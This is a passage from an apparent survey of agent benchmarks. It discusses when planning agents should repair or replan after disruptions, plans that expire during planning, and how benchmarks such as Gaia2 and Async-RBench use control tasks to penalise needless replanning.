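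The benchmark also doesn't test whether an agent can choose well between repairing and replanning, because Yuan and colleagues chose the method for each run in advance. LLM-Z3 changed so much of the itinerary partly because nothing in the method favours keeping the old one. A language model told to preserve the traveller's bookings might replan with far fewer changes.

How much a change matters depends on the traveller. *TripTide* (2025), another benchmark of disrupted trips, gives each traveller a tolerance profile, either "Flexi-Venturer" or "Plan-Bound", which is roughly equivalent to a low or high penalty for changing the plan. It also classifies disruptions by whether they affect one activity, a whole day or the overall itinerary. It gives separate scores for how well a revision preserves the traveller's original intent and how well it responds to the disruption.

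### Plans that expire before they are ready

A new plan can go out of date before the planner finishes making it, as happened to the planning agent in Snake. *Optimal Planning in a Dynamic World* (Thomas, Shimony and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens to a fast conventional planner.

In the main example, a delivery robot can take a 10-minute road or a 20-minute road, but a freight train blocks the faster road from 3:20 to 3:40. If the robot starts planning at 3:19 and assumes it will leave at once, it will choose the faster road. If planning takes two minutes, the train will have arrived by the time the plan is ready.

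Thomas and colleagues generated thousands of route-finding problems with moving obstacles on three maps and compared how long the planner took with how long its plan stayed valid. A search typically took only milliseconds, but planning took longer than the plan stayed valid in 0.6 percent of cases on the first map, 10.8 percent on the second and 11.1 percent on the third. In those cases, an agent that replans whenever its plan expires could remain at the start indefinitely.

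These percentages depend on how quickly the obstacles move, so they don't predict how often a language-model agent would get stuck. A language model plans far more slowly than this program, but a flight schedule also changes far more slowly than the grid.

The risk that a new plan will expire affects the choice between repairing and replanning. In the 30-action example with a penalty of 0.25 on change, suppose this risk is 11.1 percent and an agent whose new plan expires has to abandon the goal, for a value of 20. Replanning is then worth about 29.4 instead of 31. If repairs are quick enough to avoid the risk, the threshold for replanning rises from about 0.65 to 0.73. An agent under time pressure should therefore be more willing to repair its plan than one with plenty of time.

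Thomas and colleagues' solution is to plan in advance for every possible departure time. The robot would take the faster road if it left before 3:20, take the slower road if it left between 3:20 and 3:30, and wait for the train to pass if it was ready to leave after that. Looking up the right plan takes almost no time, but preparing the plans can be slow. On the three maps, their program prepared plans for the next 100 seconds within 100 seconds in 34.5, 36.1 and 80.5 percent of cases.

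The method also requires complete knowledge of how the obstacles will move. It suits trains that follow a timetable, but it can't prepare an agent for an unforeseen cancellation.

### Penalizing needless replanning

If every task in a benchmark contains a change that breaks the plan, an agent that replans at every disturbance is never penalized for replanning unnecessarily. To detect this habit, a benchmark needs control tasks in which something changes but the plan remains good. For example, the airline could withdraw the user's flight in one task and a different flight in its control, with a similar notice in both. In the control, the agent may look up the booking but should not change it.

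A benchmark can also charge for unnecessary changes directly. The suites in this table differ on both points.

| Benchmark | Changes that leave the plan valid | Penalty for needless replanning |
|---|---|---|
| Gaia2 | Distractor events; irrelevant messages in the Noise split | Any extra state-changing call fails the run |
| Async-RBench | Outdated and duplicate results | Lower score for damaging valid work |
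| Ye's set-shifting test | None, but one version has no change at that point | Lower share of calls to the reliable tools |
| AGNI | None, but each pair includes the unchanged task | None if the agent still completes the task |
| STT-Arena | None intended | None if the final state passes the checklist |
| Yuan and colleagues' benchmark | None; every case has a disruption | None in the success rate, but edits appear separately |

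Gaia2 fails an agent that cancels and rebooks a cab because of an irrelevant message. The same rule fails an agent that corrects its own mistake. An agent can reconsider its plan repeatedly without penalty if it makes no extra changes and misses no deadline. In Async-RBench, an agent that damages valid work gets a lower score but does not fail the whole run.

A harmless disturbance is a better control than an unchanged task for testing whether an agent keeps a good plan. Nothing happens in AGNI's original tasks that might lead an agent to drop one. The unchanged version of Ye's test is more informative than those tasks because the agent has already encountered changes to its tools.

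Checking too often is a related fault. The test of time awareness by Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues controls for it by including facts that never go out of date.

Benchmark designers could also score a disruption and its control as a pair, as AgentAbstain does with tasks that an agent should and shouldn't carry out. An agent that always replans and one that never does would then both fail every pair, because the first would fail every control and the second would fail every disruption.

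Some changes leave the old plan valid but make a better one available. If a rival airline offers a fare 25 euros lower, the existing booking still works. Switching is right if cancellation is free and wrong if it costs 40 euros, so the task has to let the agent find out what switching would cost.
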